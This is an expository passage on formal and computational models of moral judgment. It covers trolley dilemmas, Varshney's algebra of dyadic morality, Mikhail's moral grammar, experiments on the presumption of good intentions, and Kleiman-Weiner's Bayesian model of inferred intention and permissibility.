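The invented model predicts that 50% of people will accept killing one person as a means of saving seven. Allowing for sampling error, any result from about 40% to 60% would be compatible with this prediction in a study of 100 people, and any result from about 49% to 51% in a study of 10,000. The verbal hypothesis predicts only that fewer people will accept the killing as a means than as a side effect. If 95% accept it as a side effect, as the model predicts, any lower figure for the means case is compatible with the hypothesis.

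In *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, Cohen and Quinlan (2025) apply Meehl's argument to the dual-process theory, criticising it for making only directional predictions. Their own model, based on Psychological Value Theory, predicts both people's choices and how quickly they make them.

Directional predictions still have value despite Meehl's argument. He conceded that the argument may be less convincing for true experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to conditions, though he thought it was still strong there. Several directional predictions together can make a demanding test. A theory that predicts the order of approval for the switch, loop and footbridge cases has only a one-in-six chance of being right by luck, and it would fail if any pair were in the wrong order.

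A numerical prediction makes a mismatch with the data visible, but researchers still have to decide what caused it, and the theory may not be at fault. If 60% of people accepted the killing that saves seven, a defender of the invented model could suggest that some participants did not believe one man's body would stop a trolley. Meehl complained that psychologists too readily blame auxiliary assumptions in this way.

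The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Meehl's diagnosis but doubts that psychologists should imitate physics. He argues in a blog post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026), that strong models of human behaviour are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit reality. He recommends that researchers build the best models they can, knowing they are imperfect, and collect data until they can build better ones. Robinaugh and colleagues likewise see formal theories mainly as tools for developing ideas, and think most theories need a long period of revision before they are ready for Meehl's risky tests. On this view, a result of 60% for the invented model would be a reason to revise its weights or add a term, and then test it on new cases.

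### The algebra of dyadic morality

A recent attempt to formalise an entire theory of moral judgment shows how much a verbal theory can leave open. The theory, called dyadic morality, was developed by the psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues. It holds that people understand every moral case as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable patient, meaning anyone on the receiving end of an act. According to the theory, people disagree about morality because they perceive intentions, vulnerability and harm differently, even though they combine these perceptions in the same way.

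*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Varshney, 2026) expresses the theory as a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each effect from its causes. The starting variables are the agent's perceived intentionality (A), the patient's perceived vulnerability (P) and the degree to which the act seems to cause harm (H). Vulnerability and harm determine suffering (S), and suffering and intentionality determine wrongness (W). If P is zero, so is W, which is why people see nothing wrong in damaging an ordinary rock.

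Standard causal models could not represent everything in Gray's theory, so Varshney added three operators, or special rules:

- The typecasting operator makes intentionality and vulnerability inversely proportional. In an ordinary causal model, a billiard ball can strike one ball and be struck by another. People, however, find it hard to see the same individual as both a powerful agent and a vulnerable victim, which is why they struggle to sympathise with a villain who has suffered.
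- The completion operator fills in a missing agent or patient. Faced with a victimless offence, people may decide that it harms society. Faced with suffering that nobody seems to have caused, they may blame the government, God or fate.
- The valence-dependent inference mechanism lets the outcome affect the perceived intention, with bad outcomes making the agent seem to have acted more intentionally. Varshney includes it to account for the Knobe effect. The basic equations have no such link, because in them suffering depends on vulnerability and harm but not on intention.

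After applying these rules, the model calculates wrongness as W = k(A × P × H)^α. The weight k depends on the kind of act and is higher for breaking a taboo, while the exponent α represents a culture's sensitivity.

Varshney presents no evidence that the theory describes people correctly and refers readers to experiments by Gray and his colleagues. Those experiments tested the verbal theory, and nobody appears to have tested the algebra against human judgments since. Some of the equations are inconsistent with each other, which readers can check without such a test.

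If A is inversely proportional to P, then A × P is constant. Taken literally, the typecasting rule therefore makes intention and vulnerability, the theory's two central ideas, irrelevant to wrongness. The problem arises because typecasting concerns how people see a single individual, while the wrongness formula multiplies one individual's intentionality by another's vulnerability. Separate symbols for each person's intentionality and vulnerability would fix this.

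The exponent needs a clearer definition too, because its effect depends on the rating scale. Varshney interprets a value above 1 as a sign that even minor events cause outrage. If A, P and H are rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however, their product is 0.36, and an exponent of 2 reduces it to about 0.13, so the supposedly more sensitive culture is less outraged. On a scale from 0 to 7, the same exponent could increase the result. Varshney suggests collecting ratings from people or language models but does not specify the scale.

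Other parts only look formal. The equation for the third operator makes inferred intention a function g of the outcome's valence (whether it is good or bad) and the original intention, but does not specify g. It can therefore accommodate the Knobe effect but cannot predict how large the effect will be. Varshney criticises the psychologist Kurt Lewin's equation B = f(P, E), in which behaviour is a function of the person and the environment, as symbolic but unusable, and the same objection applies to g.

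The treatment of groups is more definite. Varshney proposes that people see a group as one agent and divide its agency equally among its members, so each of five bullies gets a fifth. Doubling the group's size should therefore halve the agency people attribute to each member. Psychologists could test this directly, although many would probably expect people to blame a ringleader more than the others.

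### One hypothesis, several formulas

A model can be precise and consistent and still be false. For example, a program could make the acceptability of an act depend only on whether the agent's name begins with a vowel. Anyone could derive its predictions, but nearly all of them would be wrong.

Precision can also be arbitrary. The invented model uses the numbers 0.5 and 3 to reproduce two familiar results, but other formulas would have worked equally well. The model in the second row below adds a baseline of −2 and doubles the value of each life, giving logistic(−2 + net lives saved − 3 if the harm is a means). The model in the third row removes the means penalty and instead gives a harm used as a means about 0.305 times the acceptability it would have as a side effect.

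| Invented model | Switch, five saved | Footbridge, five saved | Footbridge, seven saved | Switch, one saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Baseline of −2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Multiplied penalty | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

In all three models, harm as a means is worse, and their predictions for the two standard cases are the same. But with seven people on the track, predicted acceptance of the push in the footbridge case ranges from 29% to 73%. In the first two models, almost everyone accepts the push if it saves enough lives, while in the third, acceptance never rises above about 31%. The verbal hypothesis is compatible with all three models, even though they represent substantially different views of morality.

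The comparison also shows that a failed prediction can count against a formal model without refuting the verbal hypothesis behind it. If an experiment found that 30% of people would push the man to save seven, it would count heavily against the first two models but would not rule out the third model or the verbal hypothesis. Similarly, three of the four models of panic produced no panic attacks, but this did not refute Clark's theory, because the fourth model did produce them. Researchers could refute a verbal hypothesis this way only by ruling out every reasonable way of formalising it, unless its supporters committed themselves to one.

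Formalising too early may do harm. Meehl warned against unrealistic, premature attempts to build quantitative theories, and critics quoted in the recent debate add that many successful scientific theories are not formal. Robinaugh and colleagues disagree about the timing, arguing that "the surest path to a good formal theory is a bad formal theory", because building one exposes gaps in knowledge. When they tried to formalise the panic theory, they discovered how little evidence existed about the shape of the relationship between arousal and perceived threat.

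They also warn that equations can intimidate readers who lack the training to criticise them, and that an early success can make theorists overconfident. To counter these risks, they recommend explaining and justifying each part of a model in plain terms, and continuing to test the model on findings it was not built to explain.

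## Rules applied to a structured description of an act

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that if the human moral sense is an unconscious computational mechanism, it must be possible to program a computer to make the same judgments about intentional harm and unreasonable risk that people make intuitively. Mikhail (2011) prefaces his formal model in *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* with the demand that "every jump must be barred from our deductions", which in practice means writing down every step between hearing a story and reaching a verdict.

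Mikhail calls the rules and concepts behind these judgments a moral grammar. He thinks people first convert a story into a structured description of an act and then apply moral rules to that description, much as a listener has to sort words into subject, verb and object before noticing that the verb does not agree with its subject.

### From story to verdict in five stages

*A Non-monotonic Extension of Universal Moral Grammar Theory* (Munneke and Szymanik, 2015) summarises the process as five stages, each using the results of earlier ones. The table shows these stages applied to the switch and footbridge cases.

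| Stage | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal: what happens, in what order | The bystander throws the switch, the train turns, and it hits one man | The bystander pushes the man, he falls, and the train hits him and stops |
| Causal: what brings about what | Turning the train saves the five and also kills the one | The collision kills the man and stops the train, which saves the five |
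| Moral: which effects are good or bad | Five people live (good), one dies (bad) | Five people live (good), one dies (bad) |
| Intentional: goal, means and side effects | The goal is to save the five and the means is turning the train. The collision is a side effect | The goal is to save the five and the means are the push and the collision |
| Deontic: the verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The cases look the same at the moral stage and differ only at the intentional stage. The stories state little of this information directly, so people infer the rest, and a program would have to do the same. For example, the stories do not label anything a means or a side effect, and the footbridge story need not mention that the man objects to being pushed.

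Researchers can draw the resulting description as an act tree. The steps from the agent's first movement to the goal form the trunk, and side effects branch off it. The train's collision with the man is on a branch in the switch case and on the trunk in the footbridge case. *The Mental Representation of Human Action* proposes checking such trees with linguistic probes, which test how people describe the act. For example, "he saved the five by pushing the man" is a natural description of the footbridge case, but "he saved the five by killing the man on the side track" misdescribes the switch case. Researchers can use these probes to test the description independently of the verdict. A first study of two classic dilemmas supported the proposed trees.

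### Battery and double effect

*Universal moral grammar* treats people as intuitive lawyers and explains a large class of trolley judgments by two legal rules that people know but cannot state. One rule prohibits intentional battery, which means purposely or knowingly causing harmful or offensive contact with another person without that person's consent. In both trolley cases the bystander knows that a train will strike an unwilling man, so this rule alone would forbid both acts.

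The principle of double effect provides an exception. In Mikhail's version, an act with both good and bad effects is permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones, either as a goal or as a means.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- No morally preferable alternative is available.

Throwing the switch meets all four conditions. Pushing the man fails the first because the push is itself a battery, and it fails the second because the plan works only if the trolley hits him.

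The plan requires the train to hit the man but not to kill him. If he survived, the five would still be safe, so a defender of the push could call his death a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes it among the criticisms of the principle. Mikhail's rules avoid the problem in this case because the collision is a battery whether or not it kills him.

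Mikhail argues that even theories based on emotion, such as the dual-process hypothesis, depend on some analysis of this kind. People must recognise the push as a violent attack, for example, before they can react to it with horror.

Munneke and Szymanik give the general form of Mikhail's rules as:

D(A) ↔ A(F1, …, Fn)

Here A is an act, specified by who does what, when, and in what circumstances. D is its deontic status, such as permissible or forbidden. F1 to Fn are features of the act, and the double arrow means "if and only if". For the principle of double effect, the features are the four conditions above. Almost any theory with yes-or-no verdicts could fit this form, so the informative parts of Mikhail's model are its list of features and the stages that determine whether an act has them.

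Mikhail's full system also includes a principle of rescue, a principle of self-preservation and a calculus of risk based on the law of accidental injury. Separately, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses the principle of double effect in software to check the behaviour of autonomous systems.

### The trolley data

In Mikhail's data, 90% of people permitted the switch and 90% objected to the push, which is the usual result. The loop cases are a harder test. The verbal hypothesis left open how to classify them, but Mikhail's model counts the loop as a means case whenever only the man's body can stop the train. As the model predicts, fewer people permitted turning the train when the man was the means of stopping it (48%) than when a heavy object behind him would have stopped it anyway (62%). Hauser and colleagues found a gap of similar size.

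Other researchers have had trouble finding this gap. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, describes a study by Greene and colleagues that used loop cases modelled closely on Mikhail's. Participants tended to find both versions acceptable, with no significant difference between them. Waldmann and Dieterich found no difference between a loop case and the switch case, although the victims in their cases were injured, not killed. They also suggested that Mikhail's wording partly explained his result. His means version, unlike his side-effect version, called the man a "heavy object", which might have made the agent's treatment of him seem less humane.

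Studies with other stories do find that people judge harm as a means more severely, but May notes that the differences are often small. He thinks they fit many traditional versions of double effect less easily than a modest principle on which harm as a means is worse if all else is equal. Mikhail's rule has only two possible outputs here. It puts the loop with the man as a means in the same category as the footbridge push, although 48% of people permitted the loop case and only about 10% permitted the push.

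A modeller could keep the rule and add a part that converts its verdicts into percentages, for example by assuming that people sometimes misread the story or weigh the conditions differently. Mikhail borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, what people tacitly know, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. This distinction allows for errors, but without an account of when people err, a modeller could use it to explain away almost any mismatch between the rule and people's judgments.

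### Filling in the agent's intention

The intentional stage depends on an assumption about what the agent wants, because most trolley stories do not specify it. Someone who turns the train may want to save the five and regret the man's death, but the same sequence of causes would also fit someone who wants to kill the man and saves the five only incidentally.

Mikhail proposed that people resolve the ambiguity with a presumption of innocence. Unless they have evidence otherwise, they assume that the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) call this the good intention prior. They point out that Greene makes the same assumption in his diagrams of the trolley cases, each of which shows saving lives as the agent's goal. Nobody had properly tested this assumption before their study.

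For their first experiment they recruited 180 adults online and dropped 11 who failed an attention check. Everyone read a version of the switch case that either left out the agent's motive, said he wanted to save the five, or said he wanted to kill the one. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible and chose between two explanations for it: to save the men on the main track or to kill the man on the side track. If people presume good intentions, those told nothing about the motive should answer like those told it was good.

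The answers matched this prediction, but they had another possible explanation. A person who wanted deaths could have left the train alone to kill five people. The decision to turn it is therefore some evidence of a good aim, even for an observer who presumes nothing. Levine and colleagues ran a second experiment with 181 adults, of whom they kept 165, and reversed the numbers so that throwing the switch saved one man and killed five.

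| What participants read about the motive | Five saved, one killed: "to save" | Five saved, one killed: permissible | One saved, five killed: "to save" | One saved, five killed: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 72% | 95% | 30% |
| He wanted to save | 98% | 78% | 98% | 35% |
| He wanted to kill | 33% | 49% | 18% | 18% |

Even when the act killed five people to save one, 95% of participants who knew nothing about the motive said the agent acted to save the one. To check whether the first two groups gave the same answers about motive, Levine and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 15 to 1 in the first experiment and 8 to 1 in the second. This is good evidence for the presumption, although participants had to pick one of two motives and could not answer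 "both" or "I can't tell".

The second experiment also shows why separate stages are useful in a model. Reversing the numbers hardly changed the answers about intention, but the share who found the act permissible fell from 72% to 30%. In Mikhail's model, this change occurs at the deontic stage, where the good effects no longer outweigh the bad ones. Someone who had asked only about permissibility might have concluded that people now suspected the agent's motives.

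Other figures in the table fit the rule less well. Under the principle of double effect, it is impermissible to throw the switch in order to kill, yet 49% of participants permitted this when it saved five. Killing five to save one is also impermissible, but 30% permitted it. People seem less likely to approve of an act when one of the principle's conditions is unmet, whereas under Mikhail's rule the act is then forbidden. Levine and colleagues conclude only that intention matters alongside other factors.

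### The presumption in young children

To find out whether children make the same assumption, Levine and colleagues tested 133 children aged three to six. They first taught the children to use a scale from "really bad" to "really good" and tested only those who could use it to rate simple good and bad acts. The children then heard about Sally, who puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies. The gate also sends the squirrel to another child's cookie, which it eats. As in the adult experiments, the story gave Sally either no motive, a good motive or a bad motive.

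The researchers asked children whether Sally made the one child sad on purpose. The share who said no was 66% among those who learned nothing about her motive, 60% among those who heard that she wanted to save the five cookies, and 14% among those who heard that she wanted the squirrel to eat the one cookie. In these three groups, 60%, 72% and 22%, respectively, said she should have used the gate.

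The children's answers are less consistent than the adults'. Even among children who heard that Sally meant well, 40% said she made the child sad on purpose. On whether she should have used the gate, the Bayes factors favoured "no difference" between the first two groups by less than 2 to 1, which is almost no evidence either way. The results still show that most young children do not assume the worst of someone whose act helps some people and hurts another.

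### Good intentions and the Knobe effect

The good intention prior seems to conflict with the Knobe effect, in which people call a side effect intentional when it is bad but not when it is good. Levine and colleagues give two reasons why both could be real. First, Knobe's chairman says he does not care about the environment, and later studies suggest that people take this as a sign of some intention to harm it. When the side effect is helpful, the remark does not suggest a similar intention to help. Second, the Knobe effect is strong when researchers ask whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", but much weaker when they ask whether it was his "intention" to do so. A driver who knowingly wears out her tyres on the way to work may do it intentionally in a loose sense, but it is not her aim.

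This makes the presumption a claim about goals. A program would need one variable for what the agent is trying to achieve and another for whether the agent did this intentionally. The presumption must also yield to evidence, such as a known history of cruelty. Levine and colleagues leave open how much evidence is needed, which is a natural question for models that infer intentions by probability.

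### Adding "and nothing abnormal"

Assuming good intentions until evidence suggests otherwise is an example of default reasoning, which Munneke and Szymanik extend to the moral rules themselves. In the usual illustration, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that it can fly, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A non-monotonic logic allows this withdrawal, whereas classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new information can never cancel a conclusion that already follows.

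Moral judgments often change in the same way. People condemn a man who steals from a pharmacy, but many reconsider when they learn that he took an expensive medicine because he had no other way to save his wife's life. Munneke and Szymanik argue that Mikhail's rules have no flexible way of handling such revisions, so they add a clause:

D(A) ↔ A(F1, …, Fn) ∧ ¬ab

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and "ab" stands for "something abnormal". People assume that nothing is abnormal until they learn otherwise. The clause covers both alleviations, which excuse a bad act, and aggravations, which spoil a good one:

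Bad(A) ∧ ¬alleviation ↔ Impermissible(A)

Good(A) ∧ ¬aggravation ↔ Permissible(A)

The first formula handles the theft well. Before the wife's illness comes up, the act is bad and has no known excuse, so it is impermissible. Once the excuse appears, that verdict no longer follows. But the second formula makes only good acts permissible, so if the theft is still a bad act, it is now neither impermissible nor permissible. Munneke and Szymanik could close the gap by defining "permissible" as "not impermissible", though they would then need to rewrite the rule for aggravations.

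They describe their proposal as an extension of Mikhail's model. It keeps his stages and his explanation of the trolley cases, but the lack of a direct intention to harm now counts as an alleviation. The principle of double effect was already an exception to the prohibition of battery, but its conditions are fixed. The new clause leaves the list of exceptions open. This makes the model more realistic, since nobody could list every excuse in advance, but also less definite.

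### A test with the Knobe effect

Munneke and Szymanik use the extension to explain the Knobe effect. People want to condemn the chairman, but he could be excused because he did not aim at the harm. To protect their verdict, they say that he acted intentionally. When the side effect is helpful, they have no verdict to protect. Mikhail's original theory could explain the answers about harm if people count foreseen side effects as indirectly intentional, but Munneke and Szymanik note that it is unclear why people would not do the same for helpful ones.

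They predicted that people who find an act more immoral will also see more intention in it, and that people will see less intention when the harm is smaller. They also expected religious people to judge the act more harshly and therefore see more intention in it.

They recruited 241 people in the United States through an online service and excluded 12 who failed simple control questions. Each participant read one of eight versions of a story in which someone starts a profitable programme with a harmful side effect. This person was either a chief executive or a loving father, he either cared about the damage or did not, and the programme either destroyed one tree or severely hurt the environment. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much he intended the side effect and how immoral his action was.

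The average intention rating was 73 for the lesser harm and 80 for the greater one. Ratings of intention and immorality correlated at 0.28, so each accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Religious participants rated the action as more immoral than the others did (51 against 42) and attributed more intention (84 against 73). All these differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction.

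However, these results are weak evidence for the extension, because Knobe's own account and the bias account also imply that worse harms will seem more intentional. The experiment included no helpful side effects, so it did not test the extension's explanation of why people treat help and harm differently. The rating scale may also have confused some participants. Its top end was labelled "He fully intended the action", and the agent clearly did intend to start the programme, whatever he thought about the tree.

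The other two changes to the story, which varied whether the agent was a father or an executive and whether he cared about the damage, made no detectable difference. The second result also counts against Levine and colleagues' view that the chairman's declared indifference helps to explain the Knobe effect. Munneke and Szymanik had suggested that this indifference could be an aggravation, but after the experiment they concluded that people apparently do not consider it a valid one in this scenario.

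### Do the predictions follow from the theory?

That conclusion shows how much freedom the clause "nothing abnormal" allows. Caring does not count as an alleviation because it did not change the ratings, but it would have counted if it had, so the theory is consistent with either result. Munneke and Szymanik accept that further research must discover which kinds of alleviation and aggravation exist and when people treat them as valid. Until then, the clause is as open-ended as the unspecified function in Varshney's algebra.

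They also admit that a critic could question whether their predictions follow necessarily from the theory or whether someone could derive different ones. This doubt is justified. Their formulas take the badness of an act and any excuses as inputs and produce a moral verdict, but they contain no term for how much intention people will attribute to the agent, which is what the experiment measured. The prediction about intention comes from an additional hypothesis, stated in words, that people adjust their view of the facts to protect a verdict. A different hypothesis would give a different prediction from the same formulas. For example, people who accept lack of intention as an excuse might judge the chairman's act less immoral and leave their view of his intention unchanged.

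The extension is therefore less complete than the model it extends. In Mikhail's model, the intentional stage comes before the verdict and helps determine it. Munneke and Szymanik's explanation of the Knobe effect also needs a path from the verdict back to intention, but their formulas do not include one. To add it, Munneke and Szymanik would have to specify how strongly people resist an excuse and when they stop resisting. The model would then have to predict that people accept a lack of intention as an excuse in the switch case but not in the chairman's case.

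Munneke and Szymanik reply that a model needs separate machinery for excuses and aggravations because they are so central to moral situations. They add that their framework is meant to guide research, not to explain moral cognition completely. This is a fair defence of the added clause as a research proposal. They also suggest trying other non-monotonic logics or a Bayesian approach, and note that non-monotonic reasoning can demand too much of a brain with limited resources unless the modeller restricts it.

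### Are the rules innate?

Mikhail combines his formal model with the claim that people are born with a moral faculty comparable to the language faculty Chomsky proposed. His main argument is that children acquire a moral sense too quickly and easily for experience alone to explain. *Universal moral grammar* describes the evidence for an innate faculty as neither clear-cut nor conclusive, but as offering "at least modest support". The later *Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* still presents the search for principles common to all humans as central to this approach.

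The experiments on the good intention prior do not settle whether it is innate or learned. Levine and colleagues think it may be built into the mind, but allow that children could learn it by watching people whose acts have a single, obvious purpose. Most of the children they tested came from one county in New Jersey and generally had stable, non-violent homes. Children who often see people hurt each other deliberately might not presume good intentions.

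Martin's (2012) master's thesis, *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, distinguishes several ways Mikhail could be wrong: people may lack the particular rules he attributes to them, morality may not be innate, or it may be innate but not work as his model describes. Martin argues that the model cannot explain differences between men's and women's judgments or people's partiality towards relatives, the young and members of their own group. He still considers Mikhail's computational analysis a significant advance that future models should learn from.

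Partiality is a problem for the content of the rules, whether they are innate or learned. In the switch case, five lives outweigh one whoever the people are, so Mikhail's rule would give the same verdict if the man on the side track were the bystander's son. A modeller could add kinship to the list of features without taking a position on innateness. Martin points out that the argument from children's rapid learning depends on normal adults sharing a moral grammar. But adults could share such a grammar even if they had learned all of it.

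May notes that substantial variation across cultures would count against universal rules, but not against the idea that people have internalised rules. A programmer could model this variation by giving the deontic stage different rules for different populations, while keeping the stages that identify who did what and why.

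## Inferring what an agent intended

People presume that an agent means well until they have evidence to the contrary, but Mikhail's rules do not specify how much evidence it takes to change their minds. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues proposed a model that uses probability to infer intentions, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*. The model calculates what people with different aims would do in the agent's place and uses the agent's actual choice to estimate which aim the agent had. It then converts that estimate into a prediction of how many people will find the act permissible.

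### Plans as influence diagrams

The model represents the agent's situation with an influence diagram, a causal network with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent choices, such as whether to throw the switch. State nodes represent events, such as which track the trolley takes and whom it hits. Utility nodes hold numbers for how much the agent values the results.

The model assumes that the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility (EU), which is the average value (U) of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under the plan:

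EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

In the switch case, suppose the agent gains 5 if the five people live and loses 1 if the person on the side track dies. Throwing the switch is then worth 5 − 1 = 4. The model also subtracts a tiny amount for any departure from the default, so the agent never throws a switch without a reason.

### The removal test

The agent in the switch case foresees both the rescue and the death. To decide which of them the agent intended, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapt a test from formal theories of causation, which checks whether an effect would still have occurred without its supposed cause. They treat the agent's plan as the effect. A modeller removes an outcome from the diagram and works out the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the outcome was one of the agent's reasons for acting and counts as intended. Formally, an intention is a set of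 foreseen outcomes, with no unnecessary members, whose removal changes the best plan.

In the switch case, throwing the switch would still be the best plan if it did not kill the man, so his death is a side effect. If it did not save the five, there would be no reason to throw it, so their rescue is intended.

In the loop case, removing the man's death also changes nothing, because his body would stop the trolley even if he survived. But without the collision, the trolley would go on to hit the five, so throwing the switch would be pointless. The agent therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

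Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues invented a third case, the side-side track, to show that intentions can include future actions. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. An observer who considered only the first throw would expect it to save one person and kill five. If the agent also plans to throw the second switch, everyone lives. The test counts both rescues as intended, because the agent would not throw the first switch if the main track were empty, or the second if the five were not there.

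Mikhail's act trees also put the collision in the loop case on the path to the goal. The removal test derives such classifications from the agent's preferences, so in the switch case it counts the man's death as intended if the agent threw the switch only to kill him.

### From the act to the motive

Observers rarely know an agent's preferences. The model represents their uncertainty with probabilities and updates these by Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

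P(intention, desires, norm | act) ∝ P(desires, norm) × P(intention | desires, norm) × P(act | intention)

The rule favours combinations of desires and norms that were plausible beforehand and would have led to the observed act.

The published parameters give a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, for each track, there is a separate 5% chance that the agent wants the people on it dead. The model also adds random noise to the agent's valuations, so even a well-meaning agent sometimes makes the worse choice. If we ignore the tiny penalty for acting, these assumptions produce the following figures.

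| What the agent wants | Probability beforehand | Chance of throwing the switch to save five and kill one | Chance of throwing it to save one and kill five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 81.2% | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Only those on the side track to die | 4.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone to die | 10.2% | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Only those on the main track to die | 4.3% | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by the chance of throwing the switch shows that about 74% of all agents would throw it when doing so saves five people and kills one, including about 6% who would intend to kill. An observer who sees the switch thrown should therefore put the chance of a harmful intention at 6/74, or about 8%. If throwing the switch saves one person and kills five, only 26% of agents would throw it, and the chance of a harmful intention rises to 49%.

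That second figure looks high. When Levine and colleagues later made people choose between the two motives in a case with the same numbers, only 5% chose killing as the motive. The forced choice may explain part of the difference, since Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about each motive separately.

Norms can change the inference. The model gives a 55% chance that the agent follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. Suppose the agent saves one person and kills two. If the one is a stranger, the chance of a harmful intention is about 29%. If he is the agent's brother, it falls to about 12%, because loyalty could explain the choice without any intent to harm. Saving the brother also raises the observer's probability that the agent favours loved ones, from 55% to about 72%.

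### From intention to permissibility

The last step combines H, the probability that the agent intended harm, with L, the net number of lives saved:

permissibility = 0.8 × logistic(7 × (1 − H − 0.7)) + 0.2 × logistic(0.3 × L)

The 7 controls how steeply approval falls as a harmful intention becomes more likely, and the 0.7 sets the midpoint. If the act saves a net four lives and H is 10%, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.80. If H is 50%, the first logistic drops to 0.20 and the result to about 0.31. A moderate suspicion is therefore enough to turn most people against the act.

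The number of lives has little direct effect. Changing L from 4 to −4 lowers the result by only 0.11 if H stays the same. Most of the effect comes through the inference about motives, since someone who kills five people to save one looks more likely to have wanted them dead.

The loop case is a problem for this formula. If hitting the man counts as an intended harm, H is 1 and the formula gives about 0.16 for a net saving of four lives. If only his death counts, the loop is the same as the switch case and the formula gives about 0.8. But about half of Mikhail's and Hauser's participants permitted turning the train when only the man could stop it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the loop findings only on which case people judge less permissible.

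### The 2015 experiment

For their numerical test, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people online. Participants read 11 versions of the switch case, in which a man named Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to indicate whether Hank believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should count.

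Approval rose with the number of people saved and fell with the number killed. Participants found it less permissible to kill Hank's brother than a stranger, and saving his brother became less permissible as more people died as a result. In every configuration, they were more likely to say that Hank intended to save people than that he intended to kill. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when the act saved no net lives or when Hank turned the trolley onto his brother.

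The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. A simpler version without the separate 5% chance for each track or the 0.8 mixture weight reached 0.95, so those two parameters improve the fit only slightly.

These correlations are impressive but less decisive than they look. The published graphs compare the model with 39 average answers, all from 11 configurations that differ only in how many people are on each track and whether one is a brother. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues count five parameters, which include the 0.8 but not the 7, 0.7 or 0.3 in the permissibility formula. They did not test the fitted model on held-out cases. All 11 configurations also share the layout of the switch case, in which a death is never a means of saving anyone, so the experiment could not test how the model handles harm as a means.

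### Broken switches and valuable equipment

In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, extended the model and tested it on 58 dilemmas. The thesis keeps the influence diagrams and Bayesian inference but replaces the permissibility formula. For acts that cause harm, the new formula simplifies to:

permissibility = P(help) × (1 − P(harm)) / (1 + gap)

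P(help) and P(harm) are the probabilities that the agent intended to help and to harm, and the gap is how much worse the act's expected outcome is than the best one available. If P(help) is 90%, P(harm) is 10% and there is no gap, the result is 0.81. A gap of one life halves the result to 0.405.

The old formula averages intentions and consequences, so saving many lives partly makes up for a bad motive. The new one multiplies them, so failing badly on either is enough to make an act impermissible. This is closer to the principle of double effect, which requires an act to meet all of its conditions. However, it does not solve the problem with the loop case, because it predicts that nobody will permit hitting the man if that counts as harm.

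The first of three studies repeated the 2015 design with 202 people and added cases in which the agent does nothing. The second showed 198 people side-side tracks on which the second switch had a 0%, 40%, 90% or 100% chance of being broken. Participants generally judged doing nothing more leniently than throwing the switch, but they condemned it strongly when the second switch was certain to work, because the agent could then have saved everyone. When the second switch was unreliable and the agent gambled on it, participants inferred that the agent liked taking risks.

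In the third study, 245 people judged the owner of a train company whose equipment, worth over 20 million dollars, was sometimes on one of the tracks. When he saved one person and the equipment but five others died, participants thought he wanted to save the equipment, not to save the one person or kill the five. The model reproduces this judgment because a strong financial motive makes the other explanations unnecessary.

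Across all three studies, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with average answers, with only four fitted parameters. Kleiman-Weiner also compared the model with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of people on each track. The weighted sum had 96 parameters because it used separate weights for each question. Kleiman-Weiner repeatedly fitted both to half the data and tested them on the other half, and reports correlations of 0.94 for the intention model and 0.71 for the weighted sum. This is much better evidence than the 2015 fit, but the weighted sum was a weak comparison because it could not represent how features combine, for example that the equipment matters most when the owner has no other reason to act. None of the studies included a loop.

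The fitted numbers also changed between versions. A brother was worth 30 strangers in 2015 but 10 in the thesis, so neither figure reliably measures how much people think brothers matter. Neither version represents the mental states of the people on the tracks. Kupfer and colleagues point out that moral judgments also depend on the minds of those affected, including whether they consent and how much they can suffer.

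### What counts as a separate outcome

The result of the removal test depends on how a modeller divides events into outcomes. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) shows this with the loop case. Their version of the test fixes an outcome instead of removing it, to see whether the agent would still have acted if that outcome were going to happen anyway. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends only the collision, but if a single variable covers both, the agent also intends the death. They suggest using a single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The mathematics therefore leaves what philosophers call the problem of closeness to the modeller, who must choose the variables.

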